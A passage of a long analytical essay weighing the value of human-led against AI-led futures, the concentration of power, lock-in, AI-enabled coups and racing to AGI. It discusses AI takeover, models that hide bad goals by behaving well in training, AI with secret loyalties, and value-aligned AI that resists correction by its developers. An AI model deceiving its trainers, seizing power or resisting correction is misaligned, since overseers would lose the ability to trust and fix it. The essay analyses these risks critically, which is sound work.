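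Someone who followed this reasoning fully would not trust even their future self, whose values might shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. The only safe ruler of the universe would be the person they are right now. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion or attribute it to anyone, and he thinks many humans would do "way better-than-paperclips". He argues that anyone who fears AI because value is fragile needs a further reason to trust people, and that "humans will agree after reflection" is a convenient assumption that needs a defense.

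Later the same year, *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) separated two claims that the earlier essay had treated as one. The first is that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions will still have somewhat different values after reflection. The second, the fragility claim itself, is that if two agents' values after reflection differ even slightly, a future that intensely pursues one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. Together they imply that you should expect little value from anyone else's ideal future. Either claim could be true without the other, but the conclusion follows only if both are.

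Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about reflection is false in its extreme form, since slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values. When he tries to picture the ideal futures of various other humans, he would not be surprised to find them "pretty great". He also thinks a little niceness could do much to counter fragility. An actor who cares somewhat about what others want can give them nearly all of it if a modest amount of resources would satisfy those wants. He offers these as guesses and asks for more rigorous work on when fragility holds. They still carry some weight because the argument for fragility is itself a sketch, which shows how values could diverge under extreme optimisation but not how different they must be at the start for this to happen.

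Carlsmith also suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with total control. People have never shared one set of values, and they get along partly because checks and balances spare them from "having to find out" what their neighbours would do as dictators. The model above leaves this out by assuming that one side wins everything. On a linear view, if A and B split the universe in half and never traded, the future would be worth V for certain, the same as an even gamble on who wins. With trade, it could be worth more. However, he warns that a balance of power among agents with worthless goals is not much comfort, and that somebody with good values must have enough power to protect what they care about.

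### Three possibilities about who would agree

Forethought describes three possibilities for who would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it under good conditions, meaning that nothing major, such as an early irreversible decision, prevents it. Almost no one might converge on that view. Humans might generally converge with one another, while AIs and aliens reach different views. Or a fairly high fraction of all minds might converge, including aliens and AIs. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this breakdown to decide which possibilities deserve the most attention, but each possibility also has implications for how much human futures differ in value from AI futures and from one another.

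The table gives one illustrative set of values for each, again with s at 0.8 and p at 0.5. In the last two rows, the actors' futures stay around 0.10 because conditions may never be good enough for convergence.

| Who would converge | A's future | B's future | Misaligned AI's future | Solving alignment | Making sure of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no one, and neither actor has the right values | 0.0011 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 |
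| Almost no one, but A has nearly the right values | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Only humans | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Most minds | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

If almost no one converges and value is fragile, nearly every future is close to worthless by any given person's standard. Neither alignment nor who wins then matters much to that person, unless one of the actors happens to share their values, in which case almost everything depends on whether that actor wins. Most people are unlikely to have such an actor, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the correct moral view would be more likely to win a contest of force. If almost no one converges but value isn't fragile, the outlook can be less bleak. MacAskill thinks his own reflective preferences would probably be closer to today's common sense in such a world. A person with such preferences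 might be happy with what most human actors would do but horrified by what an AI did, so alignment would matter far more to them than which human actor wins.

If only humans converge, alignment again matters more than which human actor wins. A and B would reach the same view after enough reflection, so the choice between them matters only if one is more likely to allow that reflection and act on it. Most people who work on alignment probably have something close to this in mind. Forethought calls it a commonly held position but thinks it has become less plausible. If the target is very narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something about the world would have to make them converge, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view than for its rivals, and good arguments should persuade AIs and aliens too.

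This is persuasive about arguments, but less so about another of Forethought's examples, the possibility that good experiences reveal their own goodness, so that anyone who has one tends to believe it is good. An AI that felt nothing would not be drawn towards the correct view in this way, however intelligent it was. Humans could then converge with one another, and with any aliens who have feelings, but not with that AI. Shared human preferences might also be enough to reach the target if it is only moderately narrow.

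Forethought mentions variants in which only "co-nationals", or followers of one religion or moral worldview, converge. An American who believed the national version would have a strong reason to want the United States to win, since an American-led future might be worth a lot to them and a Chinese-led one very little. But this belief is odd, because it requires that growing up in different countries leads people to different conclusions on reflection, while the differences between an evangelical in Texas and a utilitarian in California do not. If humanity in general shares too little to hit a narrow target, a country of 340 million people who disagree about abortion, animals and God probably does too.

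If most minds would converge on the correct view, which human actor wins can matter more than alignment, because a misaligned AI might also reflect and reach that view. In the table's last row, the actors are exactly as far apart as in the row above, but solving alignment gains only 0.004, half as much as ensuring that A wins. But Forethought's condition is only that a reasonably high fraction of minds would converge, and an AI willing to seize power might not be among them.

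### How bad is the AI's future?

Other arguments also suggest that u might be above zero. The most direct is in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson considered the models of the time nicer and more honest than most people. An AI that seized power would be worse than the average AI, but perhaps not by much. Whether it seized power would depend mainly on whether it respected human control, so a takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed to teach this respect, but only moderate evidence that the AI's other goals were bad. Davidson also expects AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, for example in dealing with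 threats.

Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he raises a serious worry about his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks, which might give it drives such as making progress minute by minute or keeping code well organised, and an AI with those drives could waste most of the universe. By human takeover, he also means takeover by one person or a small group, and people who seize power that way are likely to be worse than average. So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that AI takeover would be less bad than victory by a government that is still accountable to others.

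*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where several readers were unconvinced. One thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would be better in expectation. Another pointed out that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals quite different from those their developers intended, and that an AI that has taken over has clearly not learned the intended goals.

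If Davidson is right about some human actors, solving alignment could do harm. Suppose A's future is worth 0.19, B's is worth 0.01 and a misaligned AI's is worth 0.03. Solving alignment makes things better if A's chance of winning is above one in nine. Below that, aligned futures are worth less than 0.03 on average, so solving alignment makes things worse unless someone also improves A's chances.

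Others question whether human values deserve any special standing. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view. He respects the autonomy of many humans whose values he strongly disagrees with, and he would treat AIs the same way. Respect for autonomy is a reason to give AIs some legal rights, but it isn't evidence that they would use the universe well. The online essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* observes that total utilitarians have little intrinsic reason to care whether AIs share human preferences, because what matters to them is whether beings with good lives exist.

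A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that, on this kind of view, nearly all the future's value will come from agents who deliberately try to create it, not from good lives that appear as a side effect of economic activity. This applies to humans and AIs alike. If so, V and u both depend on how much of the universe's resources goes to agents who are trying to do good, and it is hard to say in advance that misaligned AIs would devote a smaller share to this than people would. Carlsmith notes that supporters of suffering-focused views are comparatively content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. On these views, an AI that felt nothing and made nothing that felt could leave a better future than most human actors would.

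People might also be able to raise u, the value of a misaligned AI's future. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled AI*, an online post, lists work that could matter even if humans lose control. In the first table's example, raising u from 0 to 0.05 would gain 0.010, half as much as solving alignment.

Another reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that averages can mislead here, because alignment work makes a difference mainly in worlds where success is a close call. An AI that was nearly aligned is more likely to keep some human values than one whose training failed completely. If those near-failures would produce futures worth 0.04, then shifting one percentage point of probability from near-failure to success gains 0.0006, not the 0.001 calculated from the average.

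### Do humans share enough?

None of this shows with any confidence that u is high, and there is a strong case that u is much lower than the value of almost any human-led future. Humans have similar bodies and brains and learn their values from overlapping cultures. As Davidson says, most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, so the range of human values may be quite narrow, while the range of values that an AI might have could be very wide. He adds that humans still vary "massively" in how moral they are. Both the American and the Chinese governments would presumably want their citizens to be alive, healthy and rich, whereas an AI might not want any of these things.

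A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that even a dictator would want other people around, because once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves others, from love to having everyone cower before them. A terrible society might also improve as long as some humans survive, while extinction would end that possibility. Someone else replied that past conquerors spared people largely because they needed them. A dictator with advanced AI would not need them, and might find artificial companions funnier, friendlier and smarter. Neither had much evidence, because nobody has ever held that kind of power. The exchange also concerned the worst human actors, and the argument that humans share a lot is stronger for ordinary governments.

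The similarities between human actors matter most on easygoing views. If abundance and freedom are more or less enough, most human-led futures are mostly great and most AI-led ones are not. The same is true if Carlsmith's hunch about other people's ideal futures is right. Suppose A's future is worth 0.75 and B's is worth 0.65. Solving alignment then gains 0.14, and ensuring that A wins gains 0.04. But these futures are worth around 0.70, so anyone who dismisses the choice of winner for this reason also rejects MacAskill's estimate that survival would bring only 5 to 10 per cent of the possible value.

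Someone who accepts his estimate can still think it hardly matters which human actor wins, if they expect all of them to make the same mistake. For example, on MacAskill's own Saturation View, human-inspired lives might offer only a small fraction of the possible value. If no human actor would want to create any other kind of life, A's and B's futures would both be worth about 0.10, while a universe of paperclips would be worth nothing.

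The average could also be 0.10 because one human-led future in ten is close to the best and the other nine are nearly worthless. In that case, the actors might differ a great deal. If A had a 15 per cent chance of producing a future worth 1 and B had a 5 per cent chance, making sure A wins would gain 0.04, twice as much as solving alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse's account of how humanity might reach a mostly-great future fits this case better than the case of a shared mistake. They think it would most likely happen through some people with the right values bargaining with the rest, and one actor might allow much more of this bargaining than another.

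## Which features of an actor or institution would make the difference?

Backing one actor over another does good only if someone can tell in advance whose future would be better. It is hard to predict this from an actor's nationality or company name. Four features seem more predictive: how widely power is spread, whether the people who hold it keep reflecting, what those people are like, and whether minorities may pursue and trade for what they value. An actor can have some of these features without the others. For example, a democracy can forbid what a minority cares about most, while a tolerant monarch can let people live as they choose despite holding all the power.

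### How widely power is spread

Suppose that one person in a thousand would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, and that power goes to people at random. A lone ruler then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being such a person. A ruling group of ten has a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a group of a thousand a 63 per cent chance. If all eight billion people shared power, about eight million would have the right view.

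The expected share of power in the right hands is 0.1 per cent however widely power is spread. On a linear view without trade, a one-in-a-thousand chance of controlling everything is worth as much as the certainty of controlling a thousandth. Spreading power therefore helps only if a small group can achieve more than its share, by bargaining for most of what it wants or by persuading other people. MacAskill relies on both, arguing that any dictatorship loses the gains from trade between moral outlooks and that a dictator need never face an opponent's arguments.

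Elections don't guarantee that a society uses its citizens' judgement well. Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate from a short list, which is about the least information a ballot could carry. Researchers have long recommended alternatives such as approval voting, in which people may endorse several candidates, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted these recommendations to a significant degree. Changing the procedure changes who has power, so the people who benefit from the existing one resist. A poor procedure chosen early in the development of advanced AI could therefore stay in place for a long time.

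Power could also become concentrated without anyone seizing it. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that even incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken both explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit influence people have because institutions depend on them. MacAskill also thinks that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for production or defence.

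The project that builds superintelligence could gain power faster. Its leaders would have to decide whom the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is their own governing board, which would also settle any question that a written constitution left unclear. If the AI soon did more than 99 per cent of the economy's work, the board might end up governing the world, and it would also decide whether to hand power back. If this argument of MacAskill's is right, the details of a company's governance could matter far more than they usually do.

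The AI company Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This gives a small group some independence from investors, who might otherwise push for profit at the expense of safety. Whether that is good depends on who is in the group, because the same rules protect them from pressure by outsiders who are right. A small group may also lack an important moral view that few people hold. If one person in a hundred held such a view, five people picked at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of including someone who held it.

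### One decision-maker for everything

Forethought's own model of value also supports an argument for a single decision-maker. If value is the product of five scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it averages 1/32 when the scores are independent and 1/6 when they rise and fall together. A single decision-maker might link the scores, since the same wisdom or foolishness would influence every choice. MacAskill points out that this ruler could be somewhat worse on each factor and still do more good in expectation. A new calculation shows that if the ruler's common score were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.72, averaging 0.36 instead of 0.5, the expected value of the future would still match the 1/32 from independent scores.

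MacAskill acknowledges that this argument goes against his general preference for decentralised power. He distrusts it mainly because of the "terrible track record" of centralised power, and he wants people to investigate it more thoroughly before acting on it. He also doubts that people can reliably identify responsible actors. Anyone who tried to install a wise ruler would have only one chance to choose correctly.

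The historical record matters here because the model has no scores below zero. The worst ruler in it is no worse than extinction, so betting on a good one risks very little. Suppose instead that a single ruler has some chance of creating a future as bad as a perfect one is good, while dispersed power carries no such risk. A chance of about 12 per cent would cancel the ruler's advantage. If bad things count four times as much as good things, about 3 per cent would be enough, and if they count ten times as much, 1.3 per cent would be. Dispersed power does carry some of that risk, but a ruler no one can stop seems more likely to do something monstrous.

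The argument also compares one ruler with an odd alternative, in which different people each settle one factor for the whole universe. People could instead divide the resources, so that each group makes all the decisions in its own territory. Each group's scores could then move together as a ruler's would. The average value would again be 1/6 on a linear view, without everything depending on one person. So the model supports having someone coherent in charge of each region, but not necessarily the same person in charge of them all. Some questions need a common answer, such as how to divide the territory and whether anyone may make threats. It's also hard to know how closely one person's scores would move together, since a ruler could be wise about animals but have poor judgment about population ethics.

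### Whether decision-makers keep reflecting

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. Viatopia would probably have very little existential risk, many moral outlooks, many options still open, and careful procedures for major decisions. If that is the right goal, an actor's present opinions matter less than its ability to change them.

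A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a society is mistaken about an important moral question, and each year it has a 2 per cent chance of correcting the mistake and a 1 per cent chance of making it permanent. Its chance of correcting the mistake in time is about two-thirds. For a society with those two rates reversed, the chance is one-third. If each society starts with five such mistakes, and their fates are independent, the first has a 13 per cent chance of correcting them all and the second has a 0.4 per cent chance. This assumes that reflection tends to lead towards the truth, which pessimists about convergence doubt. If reflection has no consistent direction, a reflective society just takes longer to settle on an arbitrary view.

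The evidence that open societies correct themselves is mostly historical and suggestive at best. MacAskill says that moral progress often depends on debate in which people have to justify their views to others. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Max Planck, often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time." Morality might advance in the same way, as new people form their own opinions. Technology that let governments or parents choose the next generation's values would end this process. Technology for editing one's own mind could do something similar, since a religious zealot might make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member might make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it. How an actor would regulate such technologies may therefore be better evidence than how open-minded its leaders seem now.

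Institutions can also force themselves to reconsider decisions by giving them an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution naturally lapses after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States, but that the parties to such an arrangement could spend enormous resources competing for influence before each renewal.

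### What kind of people are in charge

A leader's character matters most where nobody can overrule the leader. MacAskill hopes for people who are cooperative, humble, morally serious and emotionally stable, and he thinks a global dictator would probably be none of these. He thinks people likely to become dictators are more likely than others to have "dark tetrad" traits (sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), which would make them more likely than an average person to do something extremely bad with their power, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment.

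His evidence for this is thin. A footnote cites two popular articles, one from an Italian magazine and the other a Scientific American blog post about Kim Jong-il. Dictators seldom take personality tests, so writers usually infer their traits from their actions, and traits inferred this way do little to explain those same actions. The famous cases may also be a poor guide to the future. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI, and many of them will have risen by a different route from Stalin's.

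Still, the general point doesn't require much psychology, because a modest selection effect could be enough for a single ruler to lose the advantage described earlier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a hundred would use absolute power sadistically, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to seize it. They would then make up about 9 per cent of those who succeed. If bads weigh four times as much as goods and a sadist's future would be as bad as possible, that is well above the level at which the advantage disappears.

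A cruel ruler may also do less harm than this suggests. Davidson, in his essay on human and AI takeover, observes that people with dark traits often mistreat others because they gain something by it, and a ruler who already has everything has less to gain. A commenter on the LessWrong version added that power-hungry people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. The commenter imagined a universe that is bad wherever the dictator looks, somewhat better wherever he can easily communicate, and pretty good everywhere else. On a linear view that would be a small loss, because nearly all the value is in those distant regions.

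Another reader replied that someone who only wanted power would have a use for distant galaxies, because self-replicating probes could turn everything within reach into stored energy and keep him alive for as long as physics allows. That seems a better reason to expect waste than horror, but on a linear view, wasting those galaxies would be enough to lose nearly all the possible value.

### Whether minorities have room

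Moral trade requires that people have something to offer and are allowed to buy what they want, so it depends on what the powerful let everyone else do. In MacAskill's example, people who care about digital minds could pay others to treat those minds well, even if most of society were indifferent, provided that doing so was cheap. They could not do this if the majority had banned such deals, or if one company had already claimed everything they might have offered in exchange.

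An actor can let minorities have a share of resources while giving up very little. On some moral views, a tiny fraction of the universe would give supporters nearly everything they could want. Setting aside 1 per cent of all resources for them would reduce the attainable value by only about 1 per cent on a linear view, where value grows in proportion to resources, and could take the other views from almost nothing to a near-best future. Someone unsure which view is correct would therefore have good reason to prefer an actor that would agree to this.

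MacAskill uses historical cases to show that people in power often try to entrench their values. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed scores of Catholics. The English case suggests that changing the ruler may achieve little if the rules about dissent stay the same.

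The evidence that tolerance would lead to large moral trades is much weaker. People do buy plots of rainforest to save them from logging, but people with different moral outlooks have never made a deal anywhere near the scale required for the argument to hold. The case for such trades comes mostly from economic theory.

### Why early choices might last

These features would matter little for the distant future if their effects faded. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest argument that they might last. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would eventually turn out, and much less afterwards. Society can still change after that. For example, an American or Chinese hegemon might transform its government several times, but its victory could still have determined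 much of what came later.

The main mechanism is AI that enforces a set of rules and checks its successors against stored copies of the original. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the constitution meant. He adds that rulers might stop dying. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who could design new citizens to sincerely love the regime might not even need police.

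Control of star systems could also become permanent, because they may be much easier to defend than to attack. An invader would have to cross light years of space, probably in plain view. The defender could surround the system with dust, and hitting it at close to the speed of light would damage a spacecraft like a series of nuclear explosions. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defenders would have the advantage, though he isn't confident. Claiming the systems might be quick. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's output would be enough to launch small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Whoever held a system first could then keep it, whether the original division of space was fair or unfair.

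How long a regime lasts depends on whether its risk of falling shrinks from one stage of its rule to the next. In MacAskill's example, rulers secure ten years in power, then twenty, then forty. If they had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage, about 35 per cent of such regimes would survive ten stages, or roughly 10,000 years. About 4 per cent would survive thirty stages, or ten billion years, which is longer than the sun will last, but all would eventually fall. If the risk instead halved with each stage, about 81 per cent would never fall. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic.

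### Seizure by a person or by an AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators today rely on other people to keep them in power, as the report's summary points out. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse orders, so a plotter has to win enough of them over. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is loyal only to them. Developers could build in secret loyalties, for example in military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking.

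Such a coup would concentrate power, probably in bad hands, so it does poorly on most of the features above. Davidson leans towards thinking it would be worse than an AI takeover, but concedes that an AI's values could be better than a person's on average and still vary far more, and that a takeover would select for the bad end of that range.

But human motives also include sadism and revenge, and an AI with strange goals would have no reason for either. This matters a great deal if suffering counts heavily. Suppose a human usurper's future would usually be worth 0.05 and an AI's would be worth 0. A chance of about 5 per cent that the human creates a future as bad as the best possible future is good would cancel the human's advantage. If bad outcomes count four times as much as good ones, a chance of little more than 1 per cent would be enough.

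Several commenters on the LessWrong version thought the answer depends on how hard alignment is. If training reliably produces good values, an AI that seizes power may still be fairly benign. If it doesn't, an AI that takes over probably has goals that nobody chose, and its good behaviour beforehand is weak evidence of good ones. One reader argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour is rewarded, so training can't distinguish good goals from bad ones.

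Others argued about whether present-day models are kind or only play a kind character. One reader thought the distinction was meaningless if a model plays the part in every relevant situation. But no model has ever held absolute power, so nobody has seen how one behaves in the situation that matters. The same is true of nearly every human, but we have some experience of what happens when people come close. These replies seriously weaken Davidson's argument from the niceness of current AI, but they weaken his argument about human cruelty much less.

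A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who stages a coup with AI has to entrust it with power and can't easily use other people to control it. A human coup could therefore give misaligned AI its best opportunity to take over, in which case measures against coups also protect against AI takeover. A reader of Davidson's essay argued that if an AI company fails to protect its models from theft, the people who end up directing them will be those who were willing and able to steal them. This reader expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover.

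### Should AI have values of its own?

An AI that faithfully does what its operator intends will serve a cruel operator as well as a kind one, which is much of the reason the operator's character and institutions matter. MacAskill distinguishes work on making AI corrigible, so that it accepts human correction, from work on what he calls value-alignment, which means giving AI the goal of doing good. He thinks the low expected value of human-led futures makes value-alignment more important. People will rely on AI for advice during the most consequential decisions, and an AI with good character could object to a bad decision when a merely obedient one would not.

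Giving an AI good values might also make the outcome less bad if humans lost control of it. An AI that cared about people to some degree might take over without violence, leave humanity a sovereign society on Earth, and build something worthwhile elsewhere. MacAskill admits that this argument has limited force, because developers who failed badly enough to lose control would probably have failed to instil good values too.

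However, an AI that wants to do good has a reason to resist correction by people it thinks are mistaken. If its values are slightly wrong, the resistance that might have stopped a tyrant could also stop its developers from fixing them. Suppose an obedient AI has a 20 per cent chance of a takeover that leaves nothing of value, and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.10. Suppose also that giving the AI values of its own raises the chance of takeover to 30 per cent. The change would break even when the futures without a takeover are worth about 0.114, which is a small improvement given how far 0.10 is from the top of the scale.

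But both probabilities are made up, and the calculation leaves out the order of events. People who keep AI correctable can give it more independence later, whereas an AI that resists correction may not let them reverse their decision. MacAskill therefore wants developers to pursue corrigibility and control as well, partly to gain more time. He also suggests giving AI a good way of reasoning about ethics instead of a fixed list of values. That may be easier to get right, since an AI that reasons slightly badly might correct its own mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would tend to keep them. He doubts that companies will do this. They want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, and an AI that is unsure about ethics and wants to promote the good de dicto may make judgements that are neither.

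Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a broader case in *Positive Alignment* for AI that actively supports human flourishing. They argue that most alignment research steers systems away from harm without steering them towards anything, so it produces AI that is merely "not-unsafe". Because they worry about paternalism, they want users and communities to decide which aims an AI should encourage. One user might authorise an AI to hold them to their long-term goals, for example, while another might prefer plain obedience. They also want many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. This arrangement is attractive for ordinary users, but it does little to constrain a powerful person with bad aims, who can choose the obedient version, unless one of those centres has the authority to refuse.

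OpenAI's published position is closer to obedience. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, centres on following instructions within limits the company sets. A model that keeps to the spec may decline a harmful request, but has little mandate to improve on its user's aims.

A stricter code might require a model to always accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Such rules reduce the danger of AI takeover if models follow them. But they don't make the humans in control wiser, so the more faithfully AI obeys, the more the outcome depends on who is allowed to give orders and who can cancel them.

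Making AI obedient with some exceptions may avoid much of this conflict. MacAskill discusses guarding against coups by requiring AI to follow the law and to refuse requests that would help someone seize power. He also suggests limiting even senior executives' access to the systems and buying military AI from several suppliers. An AI that refuses to help with a coup doesn't need ambitions of its own, and it can still let people switch it off. Such an AI could stop a general from overthrowing parliament, but it wouldn't stop a lawful government from using the galaxy's resources in a way that loses most of their possible value.

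## Does the argument support racing or seeking power?

Suppose someone believes that the best futures are a narrow target and that most people would aim somewhere else even after long reflection. If they also trust their own values, they seem to have a strong reason to want control. By their standards, any future that other people shape will be worth little, however kind and competent those people are. Persuasion is unlikely to help much if reflection leads people in different directions. They would therefore do the most good by gaining as much power as they could, for themselves or for the country or company whose values are closest to theirs. This reasoning may appeal most to a sincere altruist, who thinks nearly all the value of the future is at stake.

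Forethought raises this inference as an objection to its own pessimism about convergence and argues that it doesn't follow. Its reply compares what one person could achieve if almost no minds converge on the same moral view with what they could achieve if a fairly high fraction of humans, AIs and aliens come to share the correct view and act on it.

In the world without convergence, suppose a person has a billionth of all power, about eight times an equal share. The future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if this person controlled everything. That fraction is ten times their share of power because they might influence a major decision or trade with others. An extremely successful career of power-seeking, which increased their power a hundredfold, would raise the fraction to only a millionth.

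Suppose that, in the world where minds converge, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future is worth on average 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then also raises the expected value of the future by a millionth of the value of the best feasible one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than that without seeking power. They conclude that people should act mostly as if they live in the world where minds converge.

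However, the two millionths measure different things. One is a fraction of what the future would be worth under a single person's control, and the other is a fraction of the best feasible future in a world where minds agree. Comparing them assumes that the two futures are equally valuable. MacAskill partly answers this by saying that he would probably care less about what happens on a cosmic scale if minds didn't converge. He and Moorhouse call this reason "much more debatable", and it won't persuade a hedonist who wants to fill galaxies with bliss whether or not anyone agrees.

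The comparison also leaves out how likely each world is. If someone is 90 per cent confident that minds don't converge, ordinary work would have to add nine millionths in the world where they do, rather than one millionth, to match the other strategy. That may still be achievable, so the reply holds up fairly well for ordinary people.

This reply is much weaker for governments and leading AI companies. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the argument "only goes through if you are not already extremely powerful". Suppose a government with a tenth of the world's power could double it. In the world without convergence, it would gain 0.1 by its own standards, even ignoring trade. Removing all risk of catastrophe in the world with convergence would add only 0.02. To match the gain from doubling its power, the government would have to raise the average value of surviving futures from 10 to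 22.5 per cent of the best. The reply is therefore least persuasive to the actors closest to winning a race. It may not persuade their employees either, if an engineer's work adds to the power of an already powerful company.

### How much safety is a lead worth?

Actors this powerful need to compare what they gain by winning with what they risk by hurrying. In the model used earlier, s is the chance that alignment succeeds and p is the chance that actor A then wins. The two actors' futures are worth v_A and v_B, their average given those odds is V, and a future under misaligned AI is worth u. Suppose racing raises A's chance of winning by Δ but lowers the chance of alignment by δ. Racing breaks even when

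$$(s-\delta)\,\Delta\,(v_A-v_B)=\delta\,(V-u)$$

The left side is the gain from A winning instead of B when alignment still succeeds, and the right side is the loss when racing causes alignment to fail. The table sets s at 0.8, p at 0.5, V at 0.10, u at 0 and Δ at 0.1, so racing raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The rule and its numbers are a new illustration, not an estimate of any real race.

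| Value of A's future | Value of B's future | Largest loss of alignment worth accepting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.3 |
| 0.12 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 12.2 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 13.3 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 22.9 |

If the actors are alike, A should accept almost no extra risk. If A's future is much better, it can accept quite a lot. When B's future is worth nothing (u = 0), a good outcome requires both alignment and a victory for A, which starts with a 40 per cent chance of winning. Raising that chance by 10 percentage points makes a good outcome less likely if it lowers the chance of alignment by more than 13.3 points. So even someone who sees no value in any future but their own side's should limit the risk they accept to win the race. A larger sacrifice makes sense only if B's future would be worse than extinction.

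The rule treats the values of the two futures as known. Suppose A's leaders think that one side's future is worth 0.19 and the other's 0.01, but are only 60 per cent confident that theirs is the better one. The largest loss of safety worth accepting then falls from 12.2 points to 2.8. If they are more likely to be wrong than right, racing does harm even if it doesn't reduce safety.

Racing may also raise A's chance of winning by less than 10 points. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If abandoning safety measures raised A's chance by only one point, A should give up at most 0.3 points of alignment when the futures are worth 0.12 and 0.08, and at most 1.4 points when they are worth 0.19 and 0.01.

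A lead may not bring victory, either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that dominating a rival might require AI many generations ahead, not just one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) Rivals could also steal the leader's models. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop a determined, well-resourced state. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that competitors rapidly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds up those competitors.

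There are several reasons to expect racing to reduce safety somewhat. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Tests that detect a dangerous model are of little use to a developer who would lose the race by stopping. Supporters of racing answer that alignment research needs capable models, both to study and to use as researchers. That may be true, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many of the other safety tasks are political. Better models won't by themselves keep AI away from people who would misuse it, or produce a treaty that removes the loser's reason to attack.

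### War, rivals and a worse victory

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of AI. The break-even rule covers being overtaken and losing control, but not war.

War could begin if one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Superintelligent AI might, for example, find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that no attack could penetrate. Some experts think countermeasures would prevent this, but as Rendall and colleagues note, even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack. They also see reasons to doubt that war would start this way. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine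 a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the United States and China might fight anyway.

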